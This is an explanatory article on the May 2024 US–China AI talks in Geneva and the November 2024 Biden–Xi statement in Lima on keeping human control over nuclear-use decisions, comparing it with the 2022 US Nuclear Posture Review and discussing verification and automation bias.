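# The 2024 US–China AI talks and the Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons

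## What the United States sought from China before 2024

On 14 May 2024, the United States and China held their first official talks on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in Geneva. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither event produced a binding agreement, so people still ask whether either mattered. Chatham House, in *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), credited the Lima statement with easing fears that major nuclear powers might automate a launch decision. The Arms Control Association, in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), pointed out that the nuclear-armed states still share no definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations.

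The talks and the statement both grew out of American efforts that go back to 2021. Much of the debate about them depends on a few terms that officials use loosely.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people and systems that warn of an attack, inform a leader's decision and carry orders to nuclear forces. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US general John Shanahan distinguishes command and control, the work of deciding and directing forces, from NC3, the means of doing that work. Software can take over much of NC3 without making the decision. Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy on Biden's National Security Council staff, said in *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk podcast interview, that software might detect an incoming attack sooner than an analyst would, giving the president more time to think. He also gave a less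 comfortable example, a model that recommends which targets to strike.

A human in the loop is a person who must take part in a given step before a system's action goes ahead. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition for ordinary weapons, quoted by the Arms Control Association, a human is in the loop if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorize its targets. A human "on the loop" only supervises the machine and can stop it. "In the loop" is vaguer when applied to nuclear forces. DiNapoli (2026) writes in *The End of the Loop* that it generally conveys "a degree of direct human involvement". By that description, both an officer who clicks "confirm" on a computer's attack warning and a team that spends ten minutes checking the raw radar data are in the loop. The Stockholm institute SIPRI found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) that states broadly agree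 on human control but have yet to define which actions it covers.

Export controls are American rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. They don't concern nuclear launch decisions, but advanced AI runs on those chips, and Beijing treats AI and the controls as one subject. In Geneva, Newsday reported, Chinese officials responded to American complaints about China's "misuse of AI" by rebuking the United States over restrictions.

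### The American pledge

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent advisory body, in its 2019 defense authorization act. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, led it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, the commission advised the government to state publicly that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. It recommended that the government include the statement in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic account of nuclear policy, and press Russia and China to make the same commitment. The statement would not have changed American policy, which already reserved the decision to the president.

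The commission admitted that nobody could verify such promises but thought them worth having. It argued that a country confident its rivals are not building risky automated command systems has less reason to build one itself, and it called this a prisoner's dilemma. Strictly speaking, its description fits what game theorists call an assurance game, in which both players benefit from restraint as long as each believes the other will show it, so promises can help only if they are believed. In a prisoner's dilemma, an unenforceable promise does not help, because each player does better by cheating whatever the other does.

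The commission narrowed its proposal in two footnotes. It wrote that AI should assist with early warning and with checking sensors against one another to weed out false alarms. It also wrote that a pledge would probably do little about a government that automates because it trusts machines more than its people to execute a launch order. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, told ChinaTalk that Russia has an automated launch system for this reason. He also said that the popular summary of the American position, "no AI in NC3", is "profoundly wrong".

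The commission wanted a regular dialogue with China on strategic security, like the one Washington had with Moscow. China had resisted this for nearly a decade, but the commission saw an opening in Track 2 dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts of two countries, often held with government knowledge but without authority to commit anyone. Chinese specialists had taken an active part in several such dialogues on the safety of military AI. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021), written with several Chinese scholars, examined the related problem of cyber threats to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

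McGuire suggested the nuclear pledge inside the White House in mid-2021. By his account, defense officials found the idea weird and wondered why anyone would use AI for such decisions, and the pledge got into the Department of Defense's nuclear review "almost because they had bigger fish to fry". The *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), in a paragraph on accidental and unauthorized launch, commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop, without exception, for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

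That goes well beyond the commission's request for a human at the moment of authorization. "Informing" covers the warnings and analysis that arrive before the president decides, and "executing" covers the people who carry out the order. The scope depends on which actions count as critical, a question SIPRI found states had left open. On the same page, the Department of Defense conceded that despite consistent efforts it had made "little progress with the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) on strategic dialogue and crisis management.

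Britain and France took the same position that year. In a defense AI strategy of June 2022, Britain promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. On 29 July, Britain, France and the United States submitted a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) pledged "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Vaddi remembers Britain and France as following the American lead, though the public version of the American review came out only in October, after both documents. Vaddi may have had in mind the classified version, which the Pentagon had sent to Congress on 28 March, according to its *Fact Sheet 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and Missile Defense Review* (2022).

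### The dropped clause

Three of the five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty, all allies, had now made the pledge. The State Department then sought support from more governments. On 16 February 2023, at a summit in The Hague on military AI, it unveiled a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which set out twelve sets of non-binding practices that any government could endorse. The nuclear clause, quoted in the Washington Examiner article *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, repeated the three allies' wording and addressed it to states in general.

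China attended the summit and joined its separate "call to action", a loose text that 57 governments accepted, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023). It did not endorse the American declaration, and at the end of October the State Department had not yet announced any endorsements. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). The November version of the declaration no longer included the nuclear clause.

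Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, said at the United Nations on 13 November that the department had removed the sentence so that it would not become a "stumbling block" to endorsement. Many governments had welcomed the assurance, she said, but consultations had shown that the link between AI and nuclear weapons "requires much more discussion".

Jenkins did not name the governments that had balked. China probably did not decide the matter, since it was unlikely to sign anyway. In *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023), Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that Beijing frequently refuses to endorse "responsible" military practices because it considers the word politically charged. A clause can deter only states that might otherwise sign, so some of the reluctance must have come from governments friendlier to Washington.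 By mid-November, 45 countries had joined the United States in the declaration, which did not include the nuclear promise.

### Woodside

Two days after Jenkins spoke, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, for the first time in a year. The administration still wanted Xi to promise human control of nuclear weapons, though it had just removed that promise from its own declaration. According to Vaddi, the administration worked for a couple of years to get a Chinese statement that matched the American one.

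Some observers expected an agreement at the presidents' November 2023 meeting. The South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that the presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in drones and in the control of nuclear warheads. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council staffer, told Breaking Defense that any agreement with the Chinese would be "low-hanging fruit" and that human control of nuclear weapons was an ideal candidate. American officials were more guarded. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2023), held on 9 November, they told reporters not to expect a long list of results. When asked whether AI would come up, one official said it was possible.

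The presidents agreed that their governments would talk about AI. Each government then published a readout, or official summary, of the meeting, and the two differ in how they present AI. The White House wrote in its *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) that both leaders saw a need for government talks on "the risks of advanced AI systems" and on making AI safer. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), mentioned AI four times, always as a field for cooperation or dialogue and never in connection with risk or safety. Biden promised in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023) that experts from both sides would discuss "risk and safety issues", but gave no further detail. Matt Sheehan called the result "a modest deliverable" in Huang, Kardon and Sheehan's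 *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (2023).

Neither readout linked nuclear weapons to AI. The New York Times reported that the two sides had set up no formal discussions on keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, and that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, would instead keep talking with Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official. The two sides left arms control in general to working-level consultations.

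By the Chinese account, Xi complained in turn that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests" and amounted to an attempt to contain the country's development. The United States had updated its controls on chips and chip-making equipment within the past year, and Biden answered that it would continue to prevent advanced American technology from being used against its own security. So when the AI talks began, the Americans wanted to discuss dangerous systems and the Chinese wanted access to the hardware.

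### Why China held back

Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, an analysis written after the summit, treats the nuclear failure as unsurprising. The two governments seemed to have had few direct talks about military AI, so even a non-binding sentence about its nuclear use was an ambitious request. Beijing was partly responsible for the scarcity of talks, having suspended defense contacts in August 2022. In the commentary with Huang and Sheehan, Isaac Kardon describes China's long habit of withholding such contacts and then offering to resume them as a concession.

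The United States also had no new concession to offer. It had already committed to human control in the Posture Review, and Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks had repeated the pledge in early November. The Lawfare analysis suggests that this may have made a joint statement less attractive to China. It also suggests a possible role for "reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. If so, Chinese officials might have favored human control themselves and still mistrusted a statement the Americans proposed.

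This is a guess about Beijing's reasoning, and China's general reluctance to discuss nuclear policy would explain the same facts. McGuire told ChinaTalk that China is rarely willing to say anything on the subject, and it had been turning down strategic talks for years before anyone proposed a statement on AI. Reactive devaluation also doesn't easily explain why Xi accepted a simpler version of much the same offer, from the same rival, in Lima a year and a day after Woodside.

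The commission's case for mutual pledges assumed that each side worried about the other automating nuclear launches, but the commission was unsure whether China did. If Chinese planners never expected the United States to automate a launch, and the United States had published a promise not to, a matching Chinese promise would not have made China safer. It would also have required China to say slightly more about its nuclear forces than it usually does.

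Verification was the other obstacle. Inspectors can count missile silos, but the software inside a command system is secret, and Vaddi calls the way each military uses AI "a well-kept secret" too. Because trust was so low and verification so hard, the Lawfare analysis concluded that the two states might take a while to reach a shared view. According to the analysis, legally binding agreements on military AI would be very difficult to obtain, and most progress would come from small groups of states and unilateral pledges unless a crisis intervened. More talks with China, even informal and low-profile ones, would be a good sign.

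Sheehan advised Washington to put mutual awareness and the exchange of best practices ahead of formal agreements in those talks, because he thought each country's domestic rules would do more than any treaty to make AI systems safe. He said Washington also needed to find out which Chinese agency it would be dealing with. The Cyberspace Administration of China had written the country's AI regulations, but the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the Chinese delegation to Britain's AI Safety Summit earlier that November, and China's leaders had sent mixed messages about which of the two would represent the country abroad.

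## The Geneva meeting of May 2024

The first meeting took place six months after the Woodside summit. Jake Sullivan told PBS in February 2026 that he and his Chinese counterpart had drawn up the proposal for talks on AI risk, which the two presidents then adopted. Far more junior officials had to turn the proposal into an agenda, which the two governments were already describing differently before the meeting.

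American officials told reporters on Friday, 10 May, that the talks would concern "risk and safety", with an emphasis on advanced systems, and would touch on AI's role in military and national security affairs, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They ruled out joint research with China and any bargaining over "our technology protection policies", chiefly export controls. They did not want a joint statement either, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’*. When a reporter asked whether the two countries would work to keep AI out of nuclear command, an official declined to "pre-judge any specifics".

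China's Foreign Ministry announced a broader agenda. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), both sides had agreed to discuss the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last item left room for export controls. The American officials had similarly called the meeting a chance to "directly communicate respective areas of concern". They almost certainly knew that export controls were China's main concern, since they had just told the press that the controls were not negotiable.

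### The delegations and their readouts

Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), issued the day before the meeting, listed officials from the White House, the State Department and the Department of Commerce.

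Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led for China. According to the ministry's list, translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the other Chinese participants came from the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency) and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. Sheehan had wondered whether the Cyberspace Administration or the science ministry would represent China; both took part under Yang, a diplomat. Neither government listed a defense ministry among the participants.

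The talks lasted seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to Bloomberg's *Seven hours in Geneva hotel highlights US-China struggle on AI*. Each delegation had roughly nine officials, according to the version in The Japan Times. The two governments published separate readouts on 15 May. The White House gave its readout the same title as its announcement, and China's Foreign Ministry posted its readout on a WeChat account.

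| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the talks | "candid and constructive" | "in-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Subject | AI safety and risk management | AI risks, global governance and other concerns |
| Complaint | "misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and pressure" in AI |
| International rules | Global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A global framework, with the UN as the main channel |
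| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed near San Francisco |
| Nuclear weapons | No mention | No mention |

The Chinese complaint was harsher than this common English version suggests. The ministry's phrase was *xianzhi daya*, and *daya* means to suppress or hold down. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), carried on the Chinese government's English website, uses "restrictions and repression". The Associated Press report that PBS published as *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* uses the milder "restrictions and pressure". The American complaint named China directly but gave no example of misuse.

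The White House's account listed the points the United States had made but recorded no agreement on substance. China's Foreign Ministry reported that both sides saw opportunities and risks in AI and had committed to carrying out what the two presidents had agreed.

### What participants and Chinese observers said

The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) gives the most detailed account from inside the room. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Americans arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. They said the Chinese delegates dismissed worries about AI systems escaping human control as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The newspaper did not give the four attendees' names or nationalities, but they described the meeting from the American side. The high hopes they described are hard to reconcile with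 the press call, in which officials tried hard to lower expectations. The delegation may have privately wanted more than it would admit, or the attendees may have remembered the hopes as higher than they were.

Sullivan gave the newspaper two explanations. He said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also said they were less preoccupied than Americans with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. China wanted to spread AI through its economy, and he said its officials found talk of losing control "a bit abstract". Sullivan thought Xi and Wang Yi accepted the need for cooperation but felt much less urgency about it.

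Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was so uninterested in AGI or so unaware of its risks. In his view, China trails because it lacks computing power, and its technologists follow American work closely. He said many of them were impressed "to the point of despair" in 2026 by Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic. But the reaction of engineers in 2026 is weak evidence of what ministry officials believed in May 2024. Those officials' beliefs matter for diplomacy because better evidence of danger might persuade someone who finds the risk abstract, but not someone who already believes in it and feigns indifference to win concessions.

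Chinese writers describe a more productive meeting. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) describes "in-depth discussions" of AI risks and global governance. Two weeks after Geneva, Sun and Zhang (2024) compared the two countries' worries in *Keeping the genie bottled*. They wrote that an American advisory committee had listed misuse, economic disruption, interference in democracy and uncontrollable weapons among the main risks, while China was concerned with national security and social stability, including leaks of intelligence and company data and the spread of false information. If they are right, the Chinese delegates could have taken AI risk seriously and still found the American list very different from their own.

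Chinese accounts also treat export controls as relevant to the talks. Xu and Yang (2024) reported in *Talks open window for cooperation*, a China Daily article, that on 8 May, six days before the meeting, members of both parties in the US House of Representatives unveiled a bill to restrict exports of AI systems themselves. Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University told the reporters that the new channel could reduce misjudgments by letting each side explain its security concerns and development goals, but that American containment made the dialogue harder.

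In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), Li Haidong of China Foreign Affairs University defended the Chinese delegates' protest, saying that the United States tends to "weaponize AI" to keep its lead. A state newspaper has an interest in printing that view, but the delegates had some reason to be suspicious. The US government was asking them to discuss the dangers of advanced models while considering whether to deny China access to those models.

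### Who was in the room

Outside analysts often blame the choice of delegates for the talks' drift into politics and trade. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the United States brought technical experts for a detailed conversation about extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, give much the same explanation.

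The published delegation lists do not fit this account well. Judging by agencies alone, the Chinese delegation looks at least as technical as the American one. Only two of the six Chinese bodies deal mainly with foreign policy, and three deal with technology. On the American side, Chhabra and Center both held policy posts. The Department of Commerce contained both the office that runs export controls and the institute that tested AI models for safety, so its presence could suggest either a policy focus or a technical one.

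The lists of agencies show that China didn't send only diplomats, but they don't show which individuals attended. The science ministry could have sent an engineer or someone from its international office, and the White House may have brought specialists whom it did not name. Singer convenes Track 2 dialogues on AI between the two countries, so he may know more about the individuals than either government published.

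Singer's other point, that the two sides expected different conversations, has better support. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center, also makes this point in the center's podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He calls the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and thinks the governments should have aligned their agendas first. More preparation might have made the day more orderly, but the public announcements had already exposed the disagreement. China wanted relief from the controls and the Americans had decided not to discuss any, and sending different people would not have changed that.

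### Chips for safety

The Chinese delegates tried to reverse the tightening of American technology restrictions and proposed joint research projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). The Americans had ruled out both before the meeting. Singer describes a rejected "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease controls on advanced chips and Beijing would commit to stronger safety measures. He does not say who proposed it or whether China formally offered those terms, and neither government's readout mentions such an offer.

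Trading chips for safety commitments would give each side what it came for, but MacCarthy and Schonander reject such a deal because they think safety work should not depend on concessions. They want each government to test models and reduce risks for its own reasons, and to share what it learns. A deal would also be hard to enforce. Once the chips were delivered, the United States could not take them back, but China could let its safety commitments lapse, and outsiders might not be able to tell. If Sullivan is right that Chinese officials found extreme risks abstract, they might also have promised precautions without meaning to spend much on them. But refusing to trade left the American delegation with little to offer that China wanted.

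### Whether nuclear weapons came up

The day before the meeting, TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024) reported that the United States was still pressing China on human control of nuclear weapons. Yet neither readout mentions the subject. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary published a week after the meeting by RSIS, a research school in Singapore, describes it as a possible topic for future talks.

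Bloomberg's report, carried by The Japan Times, instead describes officials from both sides stressing a shared wish to prevent "nightmare scenarios like a computer-triggered nuclear war". MacCarthy and Schonander go further and write that the meeting "focused on AI military applications". That is hard to believe, because the Americans had mentioned military uses as one topic among several, neither side listed a defense ministry, and both readouts describe a discussion of AI risk and how to manage it.

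Bloomberg's account and the readouts can both be accurate. Governments leave things out of readouts, and two delegations can agree that an accidental nuclear war would be a catastrophe without discussing a commitment. The delegates most likely discussed the danger in general terms and did not negotiate a text. After Woodside, Sullivan had kept the question of AI in nuclear command for his own talks with Wang Yi, so the Geneva delegates had little reason to bargain over it. The public evidence is not enough to determine whether the Americans directly asked the Chinese delegates for a pledge of human control.

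### After Geneva

Neither readout gave a date for another meeting, but Geopolitechs called one likely because China had recommitted to the presidents' agreement and the United States wanted to keep talking. On 6 June Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said Washington was interested in continuing. The two governments could, for example, compare how they were aligning advanced AI with human values. Sun and Zhang urged both countries to make the dialogue regular because of the coming American election, and RSIS warned that a Trump administration might suspend it.

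The Biden administration never held a second round of talks. The Fudan scholars write that the two governments had scheduled one and that it did not go ahead after Trump returned to office. They give no date, so it is unclear how firm the plan was.

The two governments achieved more at the United Nations than in Geneva. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI for sustainable development without a vote, and China co-sponsored it. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, with the United States as a co-sponsor. The Geneva talks could not have led to the March resolution, which came two months earlier. An American official told reporters before the talks that the United States had "negotiated very hard" with China over its text. Better contact between the governments may have contributed to the July resolution,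 but it also suited China's long-standing preference for working through the UN. Both resolutions are non-binding and deal with civilian AI.

The Geneva meeting achieved what American officials had said they wanted, which was an exchange of views and an open channel. Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-American Studies told China Daily that a first step of this kind was "ground enough" to call the talks constructive. The aims were so modest, though, that almost any meeting would have met them. Geopolitechs called it a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", and Singer found no meaningful progress. DeepLearning.AI's *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* quotes a stricter test from Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, who said the talks would succeed if they continued. They did not continue under Biden, so they failed that test during his presidency.

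The Americans gained some of the mutual awareness that Sheehan had recommended as a first goal. If the four attendees remember the day correctly, the American delegation learned that its Chinese counterparts did not share its alarm about advanced AI and would not discuss the subject for long without bringing up chips.

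## The Lima statement: how it was reached and what it covers

Biden and Xi held their last meeting as presidents on 16 November 2024, six months after the Geneva talks, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit in Lima. Donald Trump had won the American presidential election eleven days earlier. In its readout, the White House wrote that Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), published the same sentence with "stressed" in place of "affirmed".

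Neither version of the sentence mentions AI, but both governments placed it in a passage about their AI dialogue and the resolutions they had co-sponsored at the United Nations. The White House added that the leaders wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's readout left this out, along with a line about addressing the risks of AI systems. A ministry spokesperson included both later the same day in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), and listed the nuclear sentence among the meeting's "common understandings". The ministry's readout after Woodside had not connected AI with risk, so its public language had moved closer to Washington's.

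The two governments evidently settled the wording beforehand, but each published it in its own readout, or summary, of the conversation rather than in a signed joint text. A readout creates no legal duty, and a later government can drop the position without withdrawing from a treaty. The presidents also announced no inspections, data exchanges or other ways to check what either military did. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that he "wouldn't call it an agreement", but that in US–China arms control it is "a win when you get the same sentence on two readouts". He thought the matching sentences showed that the two countries had the same intent.

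### More than a year of negotiation

Sullivan (2026) wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, which means the work began before Woodside. Joe Wang had considered the pledge easy to obtain, but Sullivan wrote that nothing comes easily from Beijing, especially on security.

The administration also made its case in public. On 2 May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva talks, State Department arms control official Paul Dean told reporters that the United States would "never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI", as Fox News reported in *State Department wants China, Russia declare AI won't control nuclear weapons*. He said Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. The Edge Malaysia quoted him as adding that it would be "very welcome in a P5 context", meaning among the five nuclear powers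 that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes. Dean spoke only about the decision, not the Posture Review's broader promise about informing the president and executing the order, so his request was already close to what Xi accepted in November.

Analysts at the consultancy Eurasia Group thought China agreed with the principle. In GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*, Jeremy Chan pointed to a March 2024 speech by Zhang Jun, then China's UN ambassador, who urged countries to keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control at all times. Chan still expected Beijing to hesitate, because the United States will not promise never to use nuclear weapons first and will not shrink its stockpile. China has a no-first-use policy, so a Chinese official could reasonably ask why Beijing should reassure Washington about AI without getting any reassurance about first use in return.

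Russia gave China another reason for caution. Sullivan wrote that Moscow had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so bilateral talks with the Americans would expose a difference between China and Russia. Russia seems to have objected at least partly to the wording. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia told the UN in December 2024 that human control of AI-equipped weapons was an important constraint, but rejected terms such as "meaningful human control" because international law does not clearly define them. Alex Brideau, also of Eurasia Group, suggested that Moscow might prefer to hold back a nuclear pledge to use in bargaining.

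In May the Biden administration was also trying to deepen its nuclear policy discussions with China, according to Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms*. The Lima sentence on human control probably came out of the separate talks between Sullivan and Wang Yi.

Neither readout explains why Xi agreed, but the narrow wording probably helped. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing Chinese network of early-warning radars and satellites, and reports American claims that China may be moving toward launching its missiles on warning of an attack. Because the promise covered only the nuclear decision itself, and not everything that informs it, it did not apply to that network. It also went little further than what Zhang had told the UN.

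Timing may have mattered too. By the Chinese account, both sides wanted a "smooth transition" to the next administration, and a promise on nuclear safety that required little of either side suited that aim. Xi got no public concession on chips in return. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that he criticized the export controls in his opening remarks, and that Biden's team was urging the incoming administration to keep them. The Chinese delegates in Geneva had turned a conversation about AI safety into one about chips, but in Lima Xi accepted the nuclear sentence despite his complaints about the controls.

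### What the sentence covers

Many accounts describe the Lima statement as broader than it is. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) reported that Biden and Xi had agreed to require "positive human action" in executing a president's nuclear decisions. According to a photo caption in Shanahan's article, they agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in the "authorization or execution" of a launch. A common shorthand is that the two countries agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

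The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not mention warning, planning, communications or the execution of an order. The 2022 American policy is much wider because it keeps a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision.

The Lima sentence rules out a computer that detects incoming missiles and fires back without consulting anyone, because no person decides to use the weapons. The 2022 American policy rules it out too. The two texts differ when a leader switches the computer on during a crisis and leaves it to fire if an attack destroys the capital. A government could argue that the leader made the decision in advance. The Lima sentence does not settle whether that counts as human control, but the American policy would require a person to take part in the launch itself.

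Suppose an AI system analyzes satellite and radar data and alerts the president to an attack. The Lima sentence would allow this system to run without human analysts, because a person would still control the decision as long as the president made it. The 2022 policy would require a person to take part before the warning arrived, since such a warning is surely critical to "informing" the president. AI could still detect the attack, and an officer who merely forwards the alert might satisfy the policy.

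In 1983 a partly automated Soviet warning system reported an American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, did not trust the data and held off raising the alarm, as the journalist Joshua Keating recounts in Anderson, Keating and Patja's *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI* (2026). A state could replace Petrov with software and still comply with the Lima sentence, provided its leader made the final choice, but the American policy would require a person in his role.

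Finally, a president might approve a strike and leave the weapons to choose their own targets. Vaddi gave the example of a president who approves "option 1A", after which autonomous systems already in the region attack the enemy's nuclear forces. He said that no American nuclear weapon works this way, but that planners might see benefits in 30 years. The Lima sentence appears to allow it, since the president did decide to use nuclear weapons, unless "the decision" means a separate decision for each weapon. The 2022 policy would almost certainly require a person to take part in the targeting, because choosing what to destroy is critical to executing the order. McGuire sees a clear line only at the initial decision and expects leaders to delegate much of what follows, some of it to AI. For now, though, he would be comfortable with also ruling out fully autonomous nuclear weapons.

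Neither text bars AI from NC3. McGuire said AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex" because it will greatly improve warning and detection. A ban would also mean different things in the two countries. According to Su and colleagues, "NC3" in China refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the American definition includes planning, decision-making and the direction of forces.

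### What a human in control can control

Critics focus on the warning system. If software supplies everything a president knows about an attack, the president's freedom to decide may mean little. People also tend to trust machines too readily, especially under pressure (automation bias). Su and colleagues warn that operators may come to mistake a machine's suggestions for their own judgment.

Shanahan thinks the problem extends well beyond NC3. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a far larger number of ordinary intelligence and communications systems feed into them or could. An analyst might use a language model to summarize reports, and the summary might shape an assessment that reaches the president with no sign that AI was used. Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments that support nuclear options.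 The Lima sentence would not require this disclosure, because a human still makes the decision.

Three weeks after Lima, Saltini and Pan (2024) argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that pledges of human control provide "little more than an illusion of safety" unless states also cap the probability of an accidental launch. They borrow the idea from civil nuclear power. In 1986 American regulators set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material from a reactor should happen less than once in a million years of operation. Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the annual risk of accidental launch below one in ten million. Analysts would list the events that could start an accident, such as an AI system reporting a threat that does not exist, and work out the chance that every safeguard then fails.

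Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system produces a convincing false alarm once every ten years. Backup sensors fail to catch one in 100 of these, human operators fail to catch one in 100 of the remainder, and the leader orders a launch on one in 100 of the warnings that get through. The yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten million, which equals the proposed limit. If automation bias leads the operators to accept half of the false alarms they see, the risk rises fiftyfold, to one in 200,000, even though the same people are in the loop.

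Real numbers are hard to find because the world has had few nuclear crises, which leaves little evidence of how operators and leaders behave in them. Saltini and Pan concede that the method handles human and organizational factors poorly and that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence. China also could not check an American estimate without studying the American command system, so a numerical limit would be no easier to verify than a promise of human control. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues more generally that verifying limits on AI in this field would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections.

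Some governments without nuclear weapons dislike the phrase "human control" for another reason. Su and colleagues report that officials from these countries have said in closed meetings that they worry the phrase may legitimize nuclear use as long as a human orders it. Su and colleagues also attribute the removal of the nuclear clause from the 2023 American declaration to doubts among such states, which would explain whose objections Jenkins had in mind.

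Supporters of the Lima statement make modest claims for it. Sullivan told reporters that day that neither country seemed about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, and called human control "a good place to start", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons*. He later wrote that the statement mattered because it showed that the two countries could manage risks together while competing. Despite his criticism, Shanahan considers it an important beginning.

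McGuire defends the narrow rule, saying that leaving the first decision to the president means "a very stressful few minutes", while automating it would add a great deal of risk for little benefit. That is a good reason to keep the rule, but it also suggests that the promise changed little, because neither government had much reason to break it. Most of its value is therefore as a precedent, which matters only if officials use it. An American official who wants to ask how China checks a computer's warning, for example, can now begin from a sentence that Xi has accepted.

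### American rules of the same months

The United States adopted more detailed rules for itself that autumn. On 24 October 2024, three weeks before Lima, Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI and an accompanying framework. According to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, the framework sorted the government's uses of AI into three regulated categories, one of them prohibited uses. The framework, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), prohibited agencies from using AI "with the intent or purpose" of removing the human from actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions.

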